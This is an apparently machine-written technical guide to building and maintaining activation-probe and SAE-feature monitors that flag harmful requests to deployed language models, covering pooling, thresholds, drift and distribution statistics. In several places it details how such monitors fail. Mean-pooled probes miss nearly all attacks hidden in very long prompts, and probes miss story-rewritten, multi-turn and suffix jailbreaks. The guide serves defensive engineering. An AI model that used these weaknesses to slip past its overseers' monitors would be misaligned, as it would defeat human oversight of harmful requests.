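# Monitoring Interpretability Features in Production: Detecting Drift and Judging Reliability

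## What a feature-based monitor reads, and what can change under it

A feature-based monitor is a small classifier attached to a large language model. While the model processes a request, the monitor turns some of the numbers the model computes internally into a score, and raises a flag if the score is high enough. Developers use such monitors mainly to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put them into user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which uses such a monitor as its first stage.

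Engineers usually fit a monitor once, on labelled examples, and leave it in place while the users, the model and the serving software change. How those changes affect the monitor depends on what it computes.

### Activations, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. Each vector has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B. Together, these numbers carry information about the text, including whether a request looks harmful.

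A linear probe extracts one such property. The engineer collects activations from harmful and harmless requests, and a standard fitting procedure such as logistic regression finds one weight per coordinate, plus an offset, that best separate the two groups. The score of an activation x is then

score = w · x + b

where w is the list of weights, b is the offset, and the dot means multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding up the results. Take a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, and a probe with w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. A token with activation (3, 1, 0) scores 2·3 − 1·1 + 0·0 − 1 = 4. The third weight is zero, so a token with activation (3, 1, 50) also scores 4. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, states the general rule: a probe registers only the component of x that lies along w, and movement in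 any perpendicular direction leaves the score as it was.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a different way to get a readable signal. It is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, with a strength on each token. For example, if the toy dictionary contains (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the activation (3, 1, 0) becomes 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0), and every other feature has strength zero. A monitor can use one feature's strength as its score or combine several. In the common design, a feature's strength is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus an offset, with negative values set to zero, so most of what follows about w, x and b also applies to features.

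### From a score to a flag

The monitor flags any request that scores at or above its threshold. Suppose the toy monitor scores nine test requests. The four harmful ones get 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the five benign ones get 2.5, 0.5, 0, −1 and −2. With the threshold at 1.5, the monitor flags three of the four harmful requests, a recall of 75%, and one of the five benign ones, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%. These two rates together are the monitor's operating point.

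AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The toy test set contains 20 harmful–benign pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 18 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. If every score rises by 1, the ordering and the AUROC stay the same, but at the old threshold of 1.5, recall becomes 100% and the FPR doubles to 40%.

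A monitor with a good AUROC can also miss many cases at a low false positive rate (FPR) from the start. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do significant harm. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on test data quite unlike their training data. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model the team tried as a monitor caught 55%. The team concluded that neither was adequate alone where a false positive directly affects a user, though a probe could work as a first filter.

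### One request, step by step

Suppose a request of three tokens reaches the toy model. The model runs the tokens through all its layers (a forward pass), and the monitor copies the activations at the layer the engineer chose in advance. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80. Cunningham and colleagues instead joined the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector, and their probe performed worse with fewer layers.

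Say the three activations are (1, 0, 3), (3, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 5). The probe scores them 1, 4 and 1. The monitor then has to pool these into one score for the request, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect:

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Pooled score | Flag at 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all token scores | 2 | yes |
| Last token | score of the final token only | 1 | no |
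| Maximum | highest token score | 4 | yes |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over a short window, here two tokens | 2.5 | yes |
| Softmax | average in which higher scores get exponentially more weight (temperature 1) | 3.7 | yes |

McKenzie and colleagues tested all of these, along with attention pooling, which learns a second set of weights for how much each token should count. A threshold applies only to the pooling rule the operator set it for, because a mean of 1.5 indicates something different from a maximum of 1.5.

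A monitor that follows the model's answer as it appears must score it before the last token, so Cunningham and colleagues keep a running score. During training, they average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens so that one outlier cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In operation, they use an exponential moving average, which combines each new token's score with the previous average and requires storing only one number.

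Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. It can stop the answer, keep the exchange for human review, or pass it to a slower and better classifier. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system, a probe score above the threshold sends the exchange to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one escalation in 110. The probe's threshold can be that low because a false positive at this stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't affect the user noticeably.

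### Why it is cheap, and why it is tied to one model

The model already computes its activations to answer, so the monitor adds little more than a multiplication and an addition per coordinate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier using the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion. McKenzie and colleagues list larger dimensions for the 27B model, which would raise the probe's total to about 670,000, but the classifier would still need more than ten thousand times as many operations. For a probe on one layer, McKenzie and colleagues estimate a reduction in computation of six orders of magnitude. These comparisons exclude the computation of the activations, which is fair only for someone who already runs the model and can access its internals.

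The drawback is that the probe fits only one checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that the decision rule is written in the coordinates of that model's activations. Another model may have more layers or longer vectors, and even if the vectors are the same length, their coordinates may carry different information. For example, a successor to the toy model could hold the same information with the first and third coordinates swapped. The token that used to give (3, 1, 0) would now give (0, 1, 3), and its score would fall from 4 to −2. The old probe would miss the request even though the successor represents it as fully as before. For a new model, an operator may therefore have to collect labelled activations, choose a layer, fit a probe and validate it all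 over again.

A text classifier is not tied to a particular model in this way, because it works from the text and classifies the same text identically whichever model produced it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) contrasts this ease of reuse with text classifiers' lack of access to the model's internal state before it has produced any output.

### Four things that can change

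**The traffic can change** when new users arrive or existing ones ask for different things. Any given request still produces the same x and the same score, but the mix of x values shifts. The operator sees a change in the flag rate or the spread of live scores, while a reference set (stored requests that the operator rescores from time to time) keeps the same scores. Harmless traffic can also cause this shift. Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound dangerous. With round figures of 1% and 35%, the overall FPR would rise from 1.3% to 4.4% if dangerous-sounding requests grew from 1% to 10% of benign traffic. Longer requests can lower the flag rate. If the three toy tokens appear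 among 97 others that score −1 each, the mean drops from 2 to −0.91, well under the threshold.

Further training changes **the model's weights**, so the same request produces a different x, while w, b and the threshold stay the same. Scores on the reference set also change, which a change in traffic cannot cause. Duan froze probes made for Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied them to versions of those models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of the test cases.

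**Serving numerics.** Operators often quantise a model, which means storing its weights or doing its arithmetic with fewer bits. This alters the stored weights too, but it doesn't train the model to do anything new, and x usually moves only a little. The toy activation (3, 1, 0) might become (2.9, 1.1, 0.1), for a score of 3.7. Scores on the reference set scatter slightly, and some requests close to the threshold cross it. In Duan's tests on the same two models (several of the formats on Qwen only), the median loss of AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantisation, and only 1.9% of cases lost 0.05 or more. An operator who changes weights and number format in the same release cannot tell from the scores alone which change made the monitor worse.

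**The definition of a violation.** Here x, w, b and every score stay the same, but the labels the operator uses to count errors change. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) builds its text classifiers from a written list of harmful and permitted content, partly so that the company can revise the list as threats evolve. A frozen probe still applies the old definition. Suppose a new policy permits the toy request that scored 4. Recall drops from 75% to 67%, the FPR rises from 20% to 33%, and AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.72. No chart of scores would show this; the operator would learn of it from reviewers overturning more flags than before.

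The definition may be unclear even if no one revises it. McKenzie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label their data, and they acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels. If the probes did learn GPT-4o's interpretation, switching to another labelling model would amount to a small change of policy.

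### Drift and loss of accuracy

Drift is a change in what goes into the formula, either different traffic (input drift) or different activations for the same traffic (model drift). Loss of accuracy means the flags are wrong more often. Either can happen without the other, so monitoring for one does not cover the other.

In the toy model, an update that moved the activation (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 50) would be a large drift with no effect on any flag. Something similar happens in real models. Tsatsos applied the probes for the four base models, unchanged, to DeepSeek-R1 distilled versions, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base models on reasoning text from a stronger model. He found that distillation had turned the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 30° to 35°. Yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe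 requests use the same alarming words. By simple geometry, the rotation alone should have left the probes with 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but they kept 88% to 98%. A likely reason is that part of the rotation was in directions perpendicular to w, though Tsatsos calls this finding exploratory.

The probes did, however, raise more false alarms on the distilled models. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, they flagged 38–68% of benign but dangerous-sounding requests, up from 29–42% on the base models. The ranking of prompts held up much better than the threshold, so an operator who watched only AUROC would have missed this increase.

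A monitor can also miss more unsafe prompts when only the prompts change. For each base model, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied it to the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. With the same weights, probe and threshold, it caught between 19% and 34% of them, because the new prompts scored lower. An operator who rescored the XSTest prompts every day as a reference set would not have detected the drop, since those scores would have stayed the same.

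## Choosing a signal and testing it before launch

Engineers building a monitor have to choose its input (raw activations or SAE features), the layer, the pooling rule, the training examples and the threshold. To compare the options fairly, they split their labelled prompts into training, validation and test sets. They train each candidate probe on the training set, then use the validation set to choose a probe and set its threshold. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate error rates after launch. If live traffic differs from the test set, the monitor can perform much worse than those estimates.

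### Raw activations or SAE features

Ideally, an SAE feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A classifier built from a few such features should then be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data, and an engineer can check what it relies on. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran labelled prompts through an SAE, picked the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative prompts, and fitted a logistic regression on those features alone.

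Several groups compared the two kinds of signal in 2025, and their results disagree. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detection of harmful intent in prompts, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get round a model's safety training (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, 2025). Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI tested detection of harassment, violence, wrong answers and sentiment (*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, 2025). Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is a vendor's account of its own product, a monitor that finds personal information in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company.

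| Study | Model | What the monitor classified | Result for SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | whole prompts, read at the last token | no average gain; often worse when the test prompts changed |
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | whole prompts, usually by the maximum over tokens | worse than a linear probe on new jailbreaks |
| Tillman and Mossing | GPT-4o | whole passages | usually better on familiar data; worse on new kinds of data in two of four cases |
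| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | single tokens | better on real data after training on synthetic data |

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help an engineer who already has other methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC, first from five standard methods on raw activations and then with SAE probes added. SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average test performance. They also tried as few as two training examples, classes of very unequal size, and up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

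When the team changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, raw activations usually did better than features. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the eight features that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on the changed prompts by 0.024.

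In the Google DeepMind tests, a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features could, and they did well on similar prompts, but on jailbreaks held back from training they did clearly worse than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It did worse on the held-back jailbreaks than the probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the original probe was using. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to a similar weakness. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

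Goodfire got the opposite result. It could not train on customers' personal data, so it trained its probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probe had higher recall on the real messages than any probe on raw activations. But a much smaller text classifier, fine-tuned on the same task, matched the SAE probe at marking the exact extent of each name or address and beat it when a partial match was enough.

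Part of the disagreement comes from pooling. Tillman and Mossing took each SAE feature's maximum over all tokens, while their raw probe read only the last token. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere. The maximum of a raw activation coordinate has no such meaning, and using it made the raw probe worse. Kantamneni and colleagues also saw an apparent gain when SAE probes read many tokens, but it disappeared once they gave raw activations a better way to combine tokens. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising SAE results repeatedly vanished after a serious search for a strong baseline.

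A weak baseline is less likely to explain Goodfire's result, because its baselines included attention probes on raw activations. Goodfire suggests other reasons, including the larger shift from synthetic to real data, the Japanese text and the smaller SAE dictionary. In an interview for Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, attributed the result to noisy data and said that raw-activation probes had beaten SAE probes in many of the company's other cases. Noise alone does not fully explain the result, given what Kantamneni and colleagues found with flipped labels. The type of task may matter more. A feature could plausibly capture a name or phone number, which occupies a few tokens, while Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may combine many concepts. None of these studies isolates the effect of task type.

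For a monitor of harmful requests, the evidence favours starting with raw activations. SAE features are worth trying for token-level tasks with poor training data, if they beat a good probe on raw activations when tested on prompts like those in production. Using them also means maintaining a second network, the SAE, and retraining it may produce different features.

### The layer

There is no standard depth at which to read a model's activations. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about 75% of the way through GPT-4o, while Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. Goodfire used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B.

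Engineers usually try several layers and compare them on data outside the test set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, divided their training examples into five parts, fitted a probe on four and scored it on the fifth, rotating through all five. They did this for each candidate layer, kept the best layer and refitted the probe on all the training examples. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when working with a single layer, because engineers can then test many probes without running the language model again. Storage and loading time grow in proportion to the number of layers.

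### Pooling and long inputs

A pooling rule that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. Kramár and colleagues found this when they built probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the model's input.

The team deliberately made the training, validation and test sets different. The ordinary benign prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another, with only non-coding prompts used for validation and only coding prompts for testing. Long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories appeared only in the test set. The team removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they matched requests in the short-prompt training data.

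For each probe design, the team trained 100 versions from different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Choosing the seed this way typically reduced the weighted test error by 0.003, much less than the 0.039 reduction from replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design.

The weighted error averages the error rates on the different sets of prompts, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on benign cybersecurity questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. A rise of one percentage point in the false alarm rate on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in the miss rate on a set of attacks. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise this error on the validation set.

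| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
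| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The formulas explain the failures on long attacks. A mean-pooled linear probe computes

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

for a prompt of n tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 300-token prompt, the mean is (1,000 − 100) / 300 = 3. The long benign prompts in the study averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the team built the long attacks in a similar way. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives a mean of −0.999, almost exactly the score of a prompt with no attack in it.

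An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

score = Σ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it, v gives the token's score, and q determines how much that score counts. The full probe adds up several such terms. Suppose q · y is 5 higher on harmful tokens than on ordinary ones, so each harmful token counts about 148 times as much. The 200 harmful tokens then have 99.7% of the total weight in the 300-token prompt, but only 3.2% in the 900,000-token prompt. To have half the weight in the longer prompt, each would have to count about 4,500 times as much as an ordinary token. In the paper's results, this probe raised no false alarms and missed 87.88% of attacks, although the paper at one point describes its problem as too many false alarms on long prompts.

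The selected probe computes the weighted average separately in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. Adding code elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower that maximum, but it can raise it because each new window gives harmless text another chance to score highly. This is why the selected probe flagged 1.23% of long benign prompts while the ordinary attention probe flagged none. Some designs that took the maximum over single tokens flagged far more, including one that flagged 82%.

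Training on long prompts also reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks, to 1.34%, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory and had to be moved in and out. The rolling-window probe got most of the same benefit when trained only on short prompts. The simpler attention probe may be enough when live prompts resemble the training prompts. In tests with Gemma-2 9B on public datasets with no shift between training and test prompts, it did as well as any design the team tried.

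The paper reports overall scores of 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but applying its stated weights to its own error rates gives 4.2% and 3.1%. Using a weight of 2 for missed attacks gives results much closer to the reported scores. The error rates for each kind of prompt are a safer guide than the overall scores.

Passing uncertain cases to a language model reduced the errors further. The probe decided alone when its score was very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the prompts in between. To find the two cut-offs, the team started with the language model classifying every prompt. They then moved prompts to the probe, working inwards from both ends of the score range and choosing those that added the least error per call saved. The best combination sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower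 weighted error than either classifier alone. Sending more made the results worse, because the language model misclassified some prompts that the probe got right. The error bars are wide, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Another option is to add a question after each passage and probe the language model's activation at the last token. Tillman and Mossing did this with GPT-4o, using questions such as whether the passage contained violence. This probe needed fewer labelled examples than the others and generalized well to new kinds of data. However, it requires another pass through the language model, which uses much of the compute a probe would otherwise save.

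### Training examples

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, including details unrelated to harm. Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another, and found that the two differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. SAE features helped them notice this, and they made the formatting uniform before their main tests. An SAE can therefore help check data even if the final monitor reads raw activations, though Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems using simpler methods.

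The training set also needs hard negatives, which are benign prompts that look harmful. Kramár and colleagues used requests that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Smith and colleagues produced theirs mechanically from harmful requests by asking the model only to count the words in each one, so the alarming text remained but the task was harmless. They kept other transformations, such as asking for synonyms, for the test set.

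Giving a monitor more examples of one attack can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues showed this with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored benign and malicious prompts. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples of one attack, which adds a specially chosen suffix to a request. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same change reduced detection of the suffix attack from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. MTK works differently from a linear probe, so these numbers may not apply to probes, but an engineer who adds examples to fix one weakness should retest the monitor on every kind of attack.

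Synthetic examples may be enough if real ones are unavailable. McKenzie and colleagues trained raw-activation probes on synthetic conversations, which generalised well to real-world data. Goodfire's raw-activation probes, which had to label single tokens, transferred less well to real data. An operator that cannot train on users' messages may still be allowed to test on them, as Goodfire did with messages from Rakuten's users.

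### Setting the threshold

Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error, which requires the operator to decide how much each kind of mistake matters relative to the other. A simpler method is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α. The operator scores a set of benign prompts and sets the threshold so that a share α of them score at or above it. With 1,000 prompts and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The operator then uses attack examples only to measure recall at that threshold.

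The position of this threshold depends on only ten prompts. A different sample of 1,000 from the same traffic would give a different tenth-highest score, so the true FPR will usually be somewhat above or below 1%. Its standard deviation is approximately

√(α(1 − α) / n)

For α = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.0031, or about 0.3 percentage points, and in 95% of samples the true rate falls between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points. For a service with a million benign requests a day, a deviation of 0.3 points means about 3,000 more or fewer flags a day than planned.

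For small budgets, the relative error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of benign prompts at or above the threshold. Ten such prompts give a relative error of 32%, and a hundred give 10%. With a budget of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 benign prompts has only one at or above the threshold, so the uncertainty is as large as the rate itself. The operator would need a sample of 10,000 to get ten prompts at or above the threshold.

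The formula assumes independent prompts, so a thousand prompts from 50 users, or many copies of one template, contain less information than it implies. If an engineer has used the same prompts to choose between many probes, the chosen probe may look better on them than it really is, so it's safer to set the final threshold on a fresh sample.

Recall estimates have sampling error too. If a monitor catches 80% of 200 test attacks, the standard error of its recall is 2.8 percentage points. With only 20 examples of a particular attack and the same recall, the standard error is about 9 points.

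### When curated prompts meet real users

A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several detectors, including a linear probe, on four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold for a false positive rate of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users. They calculated that chance could explain a false positive rate of up to about 9%.

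The linear probe's results were well above that. The table also gives the average share of attacks the probe caught across twelve kinds of jailbreak, with thresholds from each source.

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold (5% budget) | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold (5% budget) | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (5% budget) | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold (1% budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
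| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

At the Dolly threshold, the probe caught many of the attacks only because it flagged far more prompts than intended. When the team set the threshold on separate ToxicChat prompts, the FPR fell back to between 2.8% and about 5%, but the probe caught many fewer attacks.

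Thresholds set on Dolly prompts gave too many false alarms because those prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. The probe had learned to give low scores to text of that kind because its training set contained other Dolly prompts. Sample size did not explain the problem, at least for MTK, since a threshold from an equally small ToxicChat sample gave fewer false alarms. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget with Dolly thresholds. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly.

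Average recall can also hide an attack that the monitor misses completely. On Mistral, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.968 for the suffix attack, but it caught 46.6% of these attacks with a 5% budget and none with a 1% budget. MTK's detection of the suffix attack on Llama-2 changed even more sharply with the FPR, rising from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, the true FPR has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so sampling error could determine whether such a monitor catches nearly all of these attacks or very few.

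An operator should set the threshold on recent traffic from the product, check it on a separate sample of that traffic, and report recall for each kind of attack. Real traffic may contain a few attacks, and these are likely to have the highest scores. If two of the top ten prompts in a sample of 1,000 are attacks, a threshold at the tenth-highest score gives a benign FPR of about 0.8% instead of the intended 1%. A reviewer can correct this by reading the highest-scoring prompts and removing any attacks, which takes little time at these sample sizes.

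### What to store at launch

To detect later changes, the operator needs an exact record of how the monitor behaved when it was new. The reference set can include curated prompts because it is used to check whether the same inputs still get the same scores. The sample used to set the threshold is separate and has to represent real users.

| Store | Reason |
|---|---|
| Reference set: the exact text of benign prompts and some labelled attacks | Changed wording would change the scores even if the model stayed the same. |
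| Every score, per token and after pooling | The operator can see whether all scores moved together or changed order, and whether the change began before pooling. |
| Model revision, number format and version of the serving software | Each can alter the activations. |
| Chat template and system prompt | The template puts markers around each message. Smith and colleagues got good results by reading the marker that ends the user's turn, and a probe like that would read the wrong token if the template changed. |
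| Layer, and the exact point within it | "Layer 20" can be ambiguous by one. In the released MTK settings for Mistral, Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompt's activations and the stored ones came from positions one block apart. |
| Pooling rule, window length and how the system divides long text | Goodfire used sections of 128 tokens with an overlap of 32, partly because activations grow larger as the context gets longer. |
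| Probe weights, offset, training data and random seed, plus the SAE if there is one | Without these, nobody can rebuild the same monitor. |
| Threshold, the benign sample behind it, and the measured FPR and recall with the number of prompts | The counts show whether a later difference is larger than sampling error. |

The stored scores should come from the production system, because engineers often develop a probe on saved activations, and the live service may use a different number format or assemble the prompt differently. Running the reference set through both the development and production systems before launch will expose these differences, which could otherwise look like drift on the first day. Running it through the production system twice also shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

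## Detecting drift without labels

A busy service produces thousands of scores an hour from requests that nobody has labelled. The operator can still look for change by comparing each window of live traffic, such as all the requests in one hour, with a baseline. The baseline is live traffic from a period when the monitor worked as intended.

These comparisons do not measure accuracy. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) used credit data to simulate a change in which borrowers defaulted, while leaving the applicants' details unchanged. Every label-free measure stayed exactly at its baseline value. Counting a monitor's errors requires labelled samples, so unlabelled data can only give an early, low-effort warning that something needs checking.

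### What to compute

| Statistic | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | share of requests scoring at or above the threshold | harmful requests that score below the threshold |
| Mean and standard deviation of scores | over all pooled scores in the window | changes in the top 1% of scores |
| Upper quantiles | the scores that 5%, 1% and 0.1% of requests exceed | changes lower down; small windows make them noisy |
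| Firing rate of each SAE feature | share of requests on which the feature's strength is above zero | a feature that fires equally often but more strongly |
| SAE reconstruction error | squared distance between an activation and the SAE's version of it, divided by the activation's squared length | new traffic that the SAE's dictionary covers well |
| Distance from the reference set | distance from each live activation to the nearest stored one | more requests of a kind already in the set |

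The first three statistics use only scores, so they miss any change in the activations that doesn't affect the probe's score, while the others can detect it. If the toy activation (3, 1, 0) becomes (3, 1, 1), the score is still 4. But the toy SAE's only directions, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), both have a third coordinate of zero, so its reconstruction is still (3, 1, 0), and its reconstruction error rises from zero to 1/11, or 9%.

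### Comparing score distributions

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. The operator divides the scores into bands and compares the share of requests in each:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the baseline share in band j and pⱼ is the live share. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test needs no bands. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

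D = max |F_live(s) − F_baseline(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores below s, and the maximum is over all values of s. The table works out both for a monitor with a threshold of 1.5. For simplicity, it checks the K-S gap only at the edges of the bands.

| Score | Baseline | Live | PSI term | Gap in cumulative share at upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 | 10 points |
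| −2 to −1 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 10 points |
| −1 to 0 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 5 points |
| 0 to 1.5 | 9% | 13% | 0.015 | 1 point |
| 1.5 and above | 1% | 2% | 0.007 | 0 |

The PSI is 0.062 and D is 0.10. For windows of n and m scores, the K-S test is significant at the 1% level when D exceeds about

1.63 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

This change is significant with 1,000 scores in each window, where the limit is 0.073, but not with 200 in each, where the limit is 0.163.

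Operators usually judge the PSI by a rule of thumb. Conventionally, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. By either version, the change in the table counts as unimportant, although the monitor now flags twice as many requests.

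The rule also makes no adjustment for sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew a batch of records from an unchanging census dataset on each of 30 simulated days. With ten bands and a limit of 0.2, the PSI gave an alarm on all 30 days when the batch had 50 records, on about 12 days when it had 150, and on fewer than two when it had 200. This is partly because sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the batch and the baseline. For ten bands and a batch of 50 against a very large baseline, that is 0.18. An empty band also makes the PSI infinite, because the formula includes a logarithm.

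Singh found far fewer false alarms with the K-S test, on 0.2 to 0.4 days out of 30 for most batch sizes. That is suspiciously low, since a single test at the 5% level should give false alarms on 1.5 days. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the PSI's weakness in small batches than of the K-S test's true false-alarm rate.

### Changes near the threshold

Suppose 1% of requests move from just below the threshold to just above it and nothing else changes. The band from 0 to 1.5 shrinks from 9% to 8% of requests, the flagged band grows from 1% to 2%, and the PSI is 0.008. The flag rate would have to reach about 5.3% through the same kind of shift before the PSI passed 0.1.

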